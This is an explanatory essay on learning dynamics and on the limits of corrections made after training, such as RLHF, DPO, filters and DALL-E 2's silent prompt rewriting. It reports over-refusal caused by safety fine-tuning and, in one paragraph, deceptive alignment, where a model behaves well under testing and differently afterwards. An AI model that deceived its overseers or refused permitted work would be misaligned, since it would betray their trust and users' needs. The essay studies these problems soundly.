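# Making neural networks reliable through a theory of how they learn, instead of corrections after training

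## Two ways to make a trained network reliable

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent a sentence or a picture, combines them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit a large body of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The behaviour of the finished network depends on the final weights.

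Training can give a network behaviour that its developers didn't choose. It may give dangerous instructions, repeat private data, or draw every company director as a man. Developers usually correct the finished network by training it further on preferred answers or by screening its inputs and outputs. A growing number of researchers think reliable behaviour should come instead from a theory of learning dynamics, meaning how a network's weights, internal structure and behaviour change during training. With a good enough theory, developers could foresee unwanted behaviour and train the network differently.

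### What happens in training

Training needs four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set out at the start of their case for such a theory. There is the network itself, written f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ is the list of all the weights. There is a dataset of inputs paired with the outputs that the network should give. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those data. And there is a rule for changing the weights:

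θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps. The gradient, ∇L, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Subtracting the gradient moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is why the rule is called gradient descent. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The weights start as random numbers.

A network with one weight, f(x; θ) = θx, shows the arithmetic. Let the data be one example with input 1 and desired output 3. The squared-error loss is then L(θ) = (θ − 3)², and its slope is 2(θ − 3). If training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the first step takes θ to 0.6, the second takes it to 1.08, and every step cuts the remaining error by a fifth. With the same network and data but η = 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6, the second goes back to −1.32, and the error grows by a fifth each time.

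Large language models are trained with the same basic rule, with refinements, applied to billions of weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network is trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to what actually comes next. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a smaller, chosen dataset. At deployment, they normally freeze the weights and let people use the model.

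A network's training is easier to observe than the workings of a brain. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step, and that the equation of motion is known exactly because people wrote it. They argue that a theory is hard to develop because there are very many quantities, they all affect one another, and no one has yet found a simple description of the data. They also concede that practitioners found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily work.

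### Corrections after training

A correction after training is any change that developers make to a pretrained model, or to the system around it, to remove unwanted behaviour. "After training" here means after pretraining, since several of these corrections use gradient descent again.

The simplest is supervised safety fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, pair each with the answer they want (for a dangerous request, often a refusal), and continue training the network on these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the network's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. They then update the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The effects can extend beyond the answers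 that people judged. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in general, which may explain why RLHF tends to make outputs less varied.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same human comparisons without a reward model. For a request x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it lowers the loss

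−log σ( β [ log p(a|x)/p₀(a|x) − log p(b|x)/p₀(b|x) ] )

where p is the probability that the network in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how far the network may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Filters don't change the network's weights. An input filter blocks or rewrites a request before it reaches the network, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI used input filters on DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes how these filters blocked prompts and image uploads that broke the company's content policy. OpenAI also rejected uploads that contained realistic faces.

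The best-known correction that rewrites the user's request was also made to DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when asked for a picture of a CEO. On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make images of people better reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", but the announcement did not explain how it worked. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to report that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied.

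Users worked it out within hours. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes a test that Andy Baio posted on Twitter. He gave the system the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got back images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The system had probably added a word to the end of his prompt without showing him, and the image model had treated that word as the text of the sign. A spokesperson confirmed the substance of this in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), explaining that when a prompt was "underspecified", the system added a race and a gender in proportions drawn from the world's population. By this account, the correction changed the prompt and left the model's learned association between CEOs and white men intact. Offert and Phan concluded that OpenAI had fixed the user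 and not the model. OpenAI has also used silent rewriting for other purposes. Tech Policy Press's *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* describes a system that replaces a living artist's name with a generic description of the style.

### Predict, intervene, design

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) use DALL-E 2 as an example of a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film-maker's phrase for leaving a problem on set to the editors. They write that developers ask how to fine-tune an unwanted behaviour away when they could ask why the model developed it and how to avoid it. They object that such corrections break easily and, more importantly, that developers learn little from them about the next model. They accept that these safeguards are often necessary and want to supplement them.

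Their short account of DALL-E 2 leaves out that OpenAI had also worked on the training data, which bears on their argument. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images before training, then tested the filter on GLIDE, an earlier image generator. OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, whom the unfiltered copy had already favoured. The filter had cut captions containing "woman" by 14 per cent and captions containing "man" by only 6 per cent, perhaps because the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, or because the filter itself was biased.

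OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the training images. If a filter removes 75 per cent of the dog pictures and 50 per cent of the cat pictures, counting each remaining dog picture twice in the loss restores the balance. For real images, the company trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered set, and divided that by the probability that it came from the filtered one. A picture with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one, which was the only aim. The company left correcting the bias in the original data for later work.

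Changing how a network is trained is therefore no safer than correcting the network afterward if nobody can predict what the change will do. OpenAI found the side effect only because it trained both models and compared them. Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities, the first of which is this kind of prediction.

The first way is to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and ideally before it begins. Developers can already predict loss with reasonable accuracy, even for large runs, using scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute. Laboratories use these predictions to plan a run and to notice early when something is wrong. No comparable formula exists for most other properties, including bias.

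Intervening means recognising during a training run that it is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirecting it before it finishes. If a model is on course to memorise sensitive text, for instance, its developers could change the data before the model has firmly memorised it. To do this, they need to forecast where the run will end and also know which change will help at that stage.

Designing a network means choosing a property in advance and building a procedure that reliably produces it. Biderman and colleagues show how far the field is from this with a problem that the DALL-E 2 team could have faced. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportion reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Training on images with the same proportions does not produce this result, and according to the paper, no known training method does.

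They warn that the three abilities are signs of understanding, not the understanding itself. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it, or find a procedure that produces it by searching through enough configurations. A theory that allowed neither prediction nor intervention would hardly count as a theory, so the abilities are necessary, but a predictor or recipe that explains nothing is the "opaque success" that the paper criticises. For a developer who cares only about reliability, a recipe that works is good enough as long as the next run resembles the earlier ones. When the scale, data or architecture changes, the developer may be able to use the explanation to predict whether the recipe will fail.

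They use the history of flight to show what an explanation adds. Early builders altered wing shapes and control surfaces by trial and error. The Wright brothers improved on this by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiling tables. Only after Ludwig Prandtl and others developed modern aerodynamics could engineers derive these forces from the laws of fluid motion and predict how untested shapes would behave. Simon and colleagues tell the same story in a different order, in which the aeroplane came first and its success helped to motivate the theory, so the comparison does not prove that a technology has to wait for its science. It does give a rough idea of where deep learning stands, since scaling laws look much more like the Wrights' tables than Prandtl's equations.

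*Position* is inconsistent about how much the programme promises. The abstract on the conference page describes training procedures that "guarantee desired properties", while the abstract of the published paper describes procedures that "more reliably produce" them. The published conclusion still uses "guarantee". A guarantee covers every case within its terms, whereas "more reliably" claims only an improvement on present practice. The paper's examples support at most the weaker claim.

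### What "reliable" means

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, adopts the settled international definition that engineers use, under which an item is reliable if it can do what is required of it without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. Frozen weights do not wear out as a bearing does, so for a neural network the conditions that matter most are the inputs. No one can show that a large network never fails, so "without failure" has to be replaced by a rate. A network is then reliable if a stated property of its behaviour holds at a stated rate over a stated range of inputs.

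All three parts are needed. OpenAI's figure for DALL-E 2 gives a property (users see people of diverse backgrounds) and a ratio of 12, but not a rate. An increase from 1 to 12 per cent of cases would fit that ratio, and so would one from 8 to 96 per cent. The range matters as much, because adding a word to the prompt may work well for "firefighter" but fails visibly for a prompt that ends in the middle of a sentence about a sign.

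Average accuracy is a poor measure of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50 per cent, but a user can learn which tasks to hand over only with the first. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested rephrased instructions and faulty tools but not deliberate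 attacks, so even a high score would not show that an agent is reliable when users try to break it.

Failures also differ in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and for that reason Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall average. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does grave damage the rest of the time would look excellent. Aviation sets its acceptable failure rate according to severity, and the US regulator's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours.

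A reliable model also differs from a reliable training run. A run is reliable if it converges, meaning that the loss or reward settles as intended instead of swinging or collapsing. In the one-weight example, the run is reliable at η = 0.1 but not at η = 1.1. *JustRL* (2025) documents a good run at a realistic size. Over 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the average reward climbed from about −0.6 to +0.4 while the randomness of the model's choices stayed in a steady band. An engineer can see from such curves that the procedure works, but not how often the finished model will answer falsely or harmfully, or on which inputs.

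OpenAI's image generator, trained on filtered data, shows that training can succeed and still produce a model with unwanted behaviour. The company reports no trouble with the training itself, and the model matched its data, which is all that the loss measures. But the filtering had removed a disproportionate share of the women from that data. Predicting the effect on the model would have required a theory of how changes in data change behaviour, and a theory that only makes training converge would not have been enough.

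## What corrections after training change, and how well they hold

Fine-tuning changes the weights that pretraining set, using the same learning rule. Developers choose the prompts and answers to train on, but the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a correction also changes answers that no developer looked at. Some of these changes are welcome, since a network that learns to refuse one dangerous request should also refuse a rewording of it. Others make good answers worse or undo earlier training.

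In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) calculated how one step of gradient descent on one prompt changes the probabilities of the answers to another prompt.

### One step of fine-tuning

Consider a network that chooses one answer from a fixed list. For each prompt, it computes one number per answer, the answer's logit, and turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

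pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A larger logit gives a larger probability. An answer's probability can fall even if its logit stays the same, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the logits of other answers may rise.

Let u be the prompt developers train on and o another prompt they only observe. The loss on u is −log p(correct answer), as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the probability the network gives that logit's answer, minus 1 if that answer is correct. Ren and Sutherland write the list of these slopes as G(u). If the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, and the second is correct, then G(u) = (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). G(u) is the error on the trained example, and shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of the correct answer.

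Gradient descent turns this error into a change of weights. Let J(u) be the table that records how much each logit for u moves when each weight moves a little. By the chain rule, the step is

Δθ = −η J(u)ᵀ G(u)

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the table. The new weights also produce the logits for o. For a small step, those logits move by J(o) times the change in the weights, so that

Δz(o) ≈ −η J(o) J(u)ᵀ G(u) = −η K(o, u) G(u)

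The product K(o, u) = J(o) J(u)ᵀ, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two prompts are for this network. It is large when changing the same weights moves the logits of both prompts in the same direction, and zero when no weight influences the logits of both.

One correction remains, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The log-probability of an answer rises by the rise in its own logit minus the average rise over all the answers, weighted by their current probabilities. Writing that subtraction as a matrix A(o), which depends only on the current probabilities for o, gives the formula

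Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

The terms that it leaves out shrink with the square of the learning rate.

For example, the network might give the same three answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on a second prompt that it was not trained on. If K multiplies every entry of the error (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) from above by one number, and η times this number is 0.1, the logits for the second prompt move by −0.05, 0.07 and −0.02. Their average, weighted by the probabilities, is −0.035, and subtracting it from each gives log-probability changes of −0.015, 0.105 and 0.015. The probability of the second answer rises from 0.10 to about 0.111, whether or not it is a good answer to that prompt.

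Ren and Sutherland first checked this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained a small image classifier and found that a training step on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, which look similar, but hardly affected pictures that look different. The effect adds up over training, and the trained classifier tends to mix up 4 with 9, 3 with 5 and 5 with 8.

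Safety fine-tuning can go wrong in the same way. When developers train a model to refuse a dangerous request, the formula predicts more refusals for every request that the network processes similarly, including harmless ones with similar wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of this over-refusal, uses the formula to estimate how strongly training on one prompt affects the answer to another. A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), but the study considers only the first to simplify the problem. Even then, it needs an approximation to fit the calculation into a graphics processor's memory.

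Ren and Sutherland extend the formula to whole answers. A language model predicts each token from the prompt and all the tokens before it, so they treat the prompt and the answer so far as one input and add up the contributions of all the trained tokens. K then compares one prompt-answer pair with another. They can then ask how learning one answer to a prompt changes the probability of a different answer to the same prompt.

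Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and K changes as the weights move. To add the steps together, the paper assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training, and checks this for both the digits and language models. Where the assumption fails, the formula still describes each step, but computing K once at the start isn't enough to forecast the outcome of the run. So far, researchers have mostly used the formula to explain what fine-tuning did.

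### The squeezing effect

Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of chosen answers. DPO, the method from the previous section that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also lowers the probability of rejected answers by reversing the sign of the training step for them. Ren and Sutherland found that this has a side effect they call the squeezing effect.

Suppose a network gives answers A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a developer pushes D down with one step of size 1 taken directly on the logits. The reversed step adds p − 1 to D's logit and p to each of the other logits, where p is that answer's own probability. The logits of the answers that were already probable therefore rise most, and D's lost probability is not shared out among the other three. The last column shows the result of pushing A down instead.

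| Answer | Before | Change in logit when D goes down | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its change in logit, then divided by the sum of these products, which is 1.756 when D goes down. An answer gains only if its multiplier is larger than that sum. A's multiplier is exp(0.70), or 2.01, so A gains. B's is 1.22 and C's is 1.09, so both lose, even though their logits went up. A gains 0.103, of which only 0.008 comes from D. The rest comes from B and C, which the correction was not meant to penalize.

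Pushing A down has no such effect, and B, C and D all gain probability. Ren and Sutherland prove, for a simple classifier with this kind of output, that the punished answer always loses probability and the most probable other answer always gains it. They describe a trend for the remaining answers to lose probability, which is stronger when the punished answer was already improbable and when a few answers have most of the probability. Pretrained language models usually meet the second condition.

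DPO often meets the first condition as well. Developers usually run it on answers that people or other models wrote in advance, and the network being trained may give those answers a very low probability, like D's. Answers sampled from the network itself are more likely to resemble A. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason versions of DPO that use the network's own answers tend to perform better.

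The same problem arises in models that take images as well as text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already finds improbable. The loss on such a pair of answers is small because the model already separates them, but the downward push on the rejected one can remain disproportionately large. The paper attributes squeezing to this unregulated push rather than to an inherent flaw in learning from preferences. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), applies the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question against one another. A wrong answer can contain tokens that right answers also need, and penalizing those tokens makes the right answers less likely too. The thesis proposes sparing them and reports average gains on mathematics benchmarks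 for several models.

### Following answers through fine-tuning

The four-answer case has no shared weights and no preferred answer, so it cannot show how large the effect is in a real model. Ren and Sutherland measured the effect in six small language models, four from the Pythia series, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, and two from the Qwen1.5 series. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from each of two public sets of preference data. After every 25 updates, they recorded the probability each model assigned to a range of responses to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and strings of random words.

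During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answer became steadily more probable. The probability of its paraphrases rose a little at first, although the model never trained on them, and later fell. This fits the formula. Early on, the error is large and similar answers become more probable together. Later, the error shrinks, and further increases in the trained answer's probability reduce that of other answers, including the paraphrases. Random strings of words, which resemble nothing in the data, became less probable from the start.

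Ren and Sutherland also found that the model grew more likely throughout training to answer a prompt with the preferred answer to an unrelated question in the training set. They think this unwelcome effect could explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to another.

DPO lowered the probability of the rejected answer, as intended, but it also lowered the probability of the preferred answer and of nearly every other answer the researchers tracked. Three other groups had already reported the fall in the preferred answer's probability. DPO's loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 30, the loss improves as much as if the preferred answer's had risen by 20 and the rejected answer's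 had not changed.

To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked at the token that the model found most probable at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answer more slowly, from −130 to −90. DPO had therefore made the tokens that were already most probable even more so, whether or not people preferred them. They suggest that this is why models sometimes start repeating themselves after too much DPO.

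If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is improbable, making that answer more probable before DPO pushes it down should help. The researchers therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. The probabilities of the tracked answers fell more slowly, as predicted. ChatGPT and Claude 3 then judged the new model's answers against those of a model trained in the usual way. Before DPO, the new model won about 47 per cent of the comparisons with either judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude, and after six passes it won 67 and 54 per cent.

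This is better evidence than curves that fit an explanation afterwards, because the researchers used the theory to choose the change, and the probabilities moved in the direction it predicted. The win rates are harder to interpret because the new model also trained on twice as many answers, which might have helped it for other reasons, and no people judged the results. The remedy also relies on the rejected answer being reasonable in many cases. For a request about weapons, the rejected answer may be the dangerous one, and a developer would have to teach it to the model before suppressing it.

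### Further fine-tuning of a safety-trained model

Companies that buy access to a model often want to fine-tune it to suit their own documents or style. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affects the model's existing safety training. By then, Meta had released its Llama models openly and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Biderman and colleagues cite the result as a case in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards.

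Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning can show that the fine-tuning caused the loss of safeguards, since nothing else changed, but not which part of the network changed or why. The one-step formula suggests a reason. A customer's data may contain no dangerous requests, in which case nothing in the new training loss rewards the model for refusing them. But the data do contain many instructions followed by helpful answers. If K between ordinary and dangerous instructions is well above zero, every step that makes the model more likely to comply with ordinary instructions also makes it slightly more likely to comply with dangerous ones. This remains a conjecture, because Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of answers and did not test refusals. The fine-tuned models are also several generations old, so the finding shows that harmless fine-tuning can remove safeguards,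 but not how often it does so now.

In a policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI (2024) points out that even if a company keeps its model's weights private, customers can alter the model through a fine-tuning service, which brings its risks closer to those of an open model. Researchers have also repeatedly bypassed safety training without changing any weights.

Deleting something from a trained network is also difficult. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments on memorised text in which more than half of the interventions that reproduced the text relied only on parts of the network that serve language in general. In those cases there was no separate store to delete, which helps to explain why removing memorised material often makes a model worse at everything else. They also cite work in which language models relearned concepts that researchers had removed.

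These experiments do not address deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but differently afterwards. Barez and colleagues write that neither RLHF nor red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) is robust against it. Because RLHF rewards the answers that human judges see, it would equally reward two models that gave the judges identical answers but gave different ones later.

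Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a network. In the LIMA experiment, 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to bring out strong abilities, which suggests that the network already had them. Other researchers found that fine-tuning strengthened circuits that pretraining had already formed. A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out a particular computation. But there is also evidence that longer fine-tuning can alter the circuits themselves, depending on how hard the task is and how well the model did it beforehand. If a correction makes only a shallow change, the old behaviour may be able to return.

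### Biases that begin in pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used experiments to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number shifts a person's estimate. To test a model for anchoring, the researchers ask what share of a budget it would allocate, then ask again after mentioning 74 per cent. They scale the difference between the two answers to a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction. Their main benchmark covers 30 biases with 1,000 cases each, and they added two more biases from earlier work.

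The study used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that instruction fine-tuning had affected differently. One test measures how much a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgement of a valid argument. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero, with 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The difference could have come from the pretrained models or from the instructions, since each model was fine-tuned on a different instruction set.

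The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on both instruction sets, repeating every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Models that shared an instruction set should have similar scores across all 32 biases if the biases came from the instructions, while models built from the same pretrained model should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues found that grouping the results by pretrained model fitted them better than grouping by instruction set or using the groups a clustering algorithm found unaided. The random seeds made only a small difference. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned on two shared datasets gave the same result.

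On the test above, the pretrained models had almost no measurable bias, and fine-tuning produced large scores in opposite directions, so the biases did not simply survive fine-tuning. The paper's hypothesis is that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that fine-tuning brings out, but this tendency was inferred, not measured. A developer who tested only the pretrained models for this bias would have found no cause for concern.

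The swap is a real experiment, so it supports the causal claim that the choice of pretrained model matters more than the choice among these instruction sets. It can't isolate what in pretraining is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in data. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added ones. A method that changes the network less might make pretraining look more important. However, their LoRA setting closely approximates full fine-tuning, and the Llama and Mistral versions, which were fully fine-tuned, also help to address this concern.

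Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, come closer to identifying the responsible part of pretraining, though for a different sort of model and bias. They examined 131 versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions and is part of many image generators. CLIP represents each picture or word as a list of numbers. The researchers took pictures or words representing two groups, such as European American and African American people, and measured how much closer their lists were to those for pleasant things than to those for unpleasant ones. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation over both groups. They ran 26 such tests on each model, for a total of 3,406 measurements.

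In 79 per cent of these, the association ran in the same direction as in people. A regression then related d to the choice of dataset, its size, the architecture and the number of weights. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, whose makers had replaced names with a generic word for "person". Models trained on DFN, a collection that a neural network had filtered for quality, had effect sizes 0.608 higher than the baseline. For most other families of datasets, the difference was between 0.31 and 0.40. OpenAI had a similar experience with its image filter, a reasonable way of cleaning the data that made an unwanted association stronger.

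The study used 131 existing models rather than assigning datasets at random, and the model families differ in many ways besides their filtering. The regression is therefore better at predicting which models will be biased than at explaining why. Ghate and colleagues report as a main finding that stronger bias often accompanies better performance, but the strongest correlations concern associations that do no social harm, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. In the tests on social groups, race showed a positive correlation only when both the people and the concepts appeared as images, and the significant correlations for gender were negative.

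Ghate and colleagues show that the choice of pretraining data predicts the bias of a pretrained model, which is a reason to attend to that data. They did not fine-tune any models, so their results don't show how much of the bias a later correction could remove. Biderman and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning, and conclude that corrections after training may be fundamentally limited. The experiment by Itzhak and colleagues is better evidence that the bias persists, but it tested only ordinary instruction data, and a dataset designed to reduce bias might remove more of it.

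### The case for correcting a finished model

Many people who work on safety defend corrections after training because companies are deploying models now, and a theory of training that prevents unwanted behaviour might be years away. Biderman and colleagues call this view safety pragmatism, and reply that many recurring failures, including the ease with which people get past safeguards, are a direct result of fixing problems afterwards. The evidence for this reply is weak, because the fact that corrected models fail doesn't show that the correction caused the failure. Someone would have to test whether equally capable models whose good behaviour came from pretraining fail less often than today's models.

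Corrections also affect answers beyond the examples developers write. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers widened throughout training. The log-probability of paraphrases of the rejected answers also fell faster than that of paraphrases of the preferred ones, though the models had trained on neither. The similarity term that spreads harm to unrelated prompts also extends a correction to wordings developers didn't anticipate. The balance between these effects depends on which prompts the network processes alike, which developers can measure on a sample before releasing the model.

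According to Biderman and colleagues, RLHF can reduce a bias when the people who compare the model's answers object to it, or introduce a new one when those people are unrepresentative. Developers can at least repeat RLHF with different people, which costs far less than pretraining a large model again.

A crude correction sometimes holds better than a subtle one. Google Photos became notorious for labelling Black users as apes. Biderman and colleagues recount that Google tried for years to fix this and eventually turned off primate recognition altogether. More than a decade after the incident, the app still could not recognise a gorilla. They rightly present this as a failure to find the root cause. But if the requirement is only that the app never applies this label to a person, removing the label meets it for every photograph, and few users need the lost feature. The same approach would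 rarely work for a language model, because few of its unwanted behaviours depend on a single label that a developer could remove.

How well a correction holds also depends on who can change the model afterwards. A company that keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service can rule out the kind of loss that Qi and colleagues described, so its safeguards only have to withstand what users type. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it has to retest the safeguards on every customised version. If it publishes the weights, it cannot test every version, because it cannot know how many exist.

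## Networks whose training can be solved exactly

Ren and Sutherland's formula describes one step of training, and nobody can yet add up the steps to predict a finished language model. For some much simpler networks, researchers can calculate before training what the network will have learned by any point in it.

The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the ideal as an exact solution for how training and test error change over time, for networks of any depth and data of any structure. The solutions found so far hold only under restrictions on the network, the data or the starting weights, and often on all three.

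### A network with two weights

Consider a network that multiplies its input x by a weight b and then multiplies the result by a weight a, so that f(x) = abx. The correct output is sx, where s is the strength of the feature that the network has to learn. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the average loss is

L(a, b) = ½(s − ab)²

When the learning rate is very small, the steps of gradient descent merge into a smooth motion called gradient flow. Time, t, is then the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the weights move according to

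da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Along this path a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so weights that start equal stay equal. Let u = ab be the strength that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). When a = b, both squares equal u, which gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again as u approaches s. Plotted against time, u follows an S-shaped curve. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

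u(t) = s exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

and u reaches half of s at time ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s.

A network with two such pairs of weights can learn two features, one of strength 3 and one of strength 1. If both products start at 0.001, the strong feature reaches half its final strength at time 1.33 and the weak one at time 3.45. If training stops at time 2, the network has learned 2.95 of the strong feature's 3 and only 0.05 of the weak feature's 1. A developer can calculate this in advance from the two strengths, the starting value and the stopping time. Because the network is linear, the two learned strengths also determine its output for every input, so the developer can predict how it will behave without testing it.

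If the weak feature were an unwanted bias, stopping training at time 2 would keep out about 95 per cent of it. But the order of learning depends only on strength, so if the bias were the strong feature, the network would learn it first, and no stopping time would give the wanted feature without it.

### Many features at once

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that the same equation governs much larger networks. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one table of weights after another and do nothing else. With two tables, the output is W₂W₁x. A single table could compute the same function, but using two changes the training, because the slope for each table depends on the current values in the other.

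For these networks, the training data enter through a matrix C, which records how strongly each output varies with each input. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits C into modes:

C = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs, q, with a pattern of outputs, p. In data about living things, one mode might link birds to wings and feathers. The singular value, s, measures the strength of the link.

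Saxe and colleagues make two assumptions beyond gradient flow. First, the inputs must be whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance), which developers can arrange by preprocessing the data. Second, the initial weights must line up with the modes, so that each mode passes through the hidden layer along its own direction. The modes then do not affect one another. If the two layers also start in balance, the strength u of each mode obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u), where s is the mode's singular value. The network learns the modes with the largest singular values first, each in a time roughly proportional to 1/s. If the hidden layer can represent only ten modes, the network ends up learning the ten with the largest singular values.

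Aligning the initial weights with the modes, as the solutions assume, requires calculating the modes first. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared their curves with networks that started from small random weights. The data were 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches had similar features. The linear network followed the curves closely, with some delay, and so did a network with the non-linear tanh function in its hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues warned that the tanh network's match probably depended on the task, and that their solutions should lose accuracy once a network's non-linear steps begin to matter.

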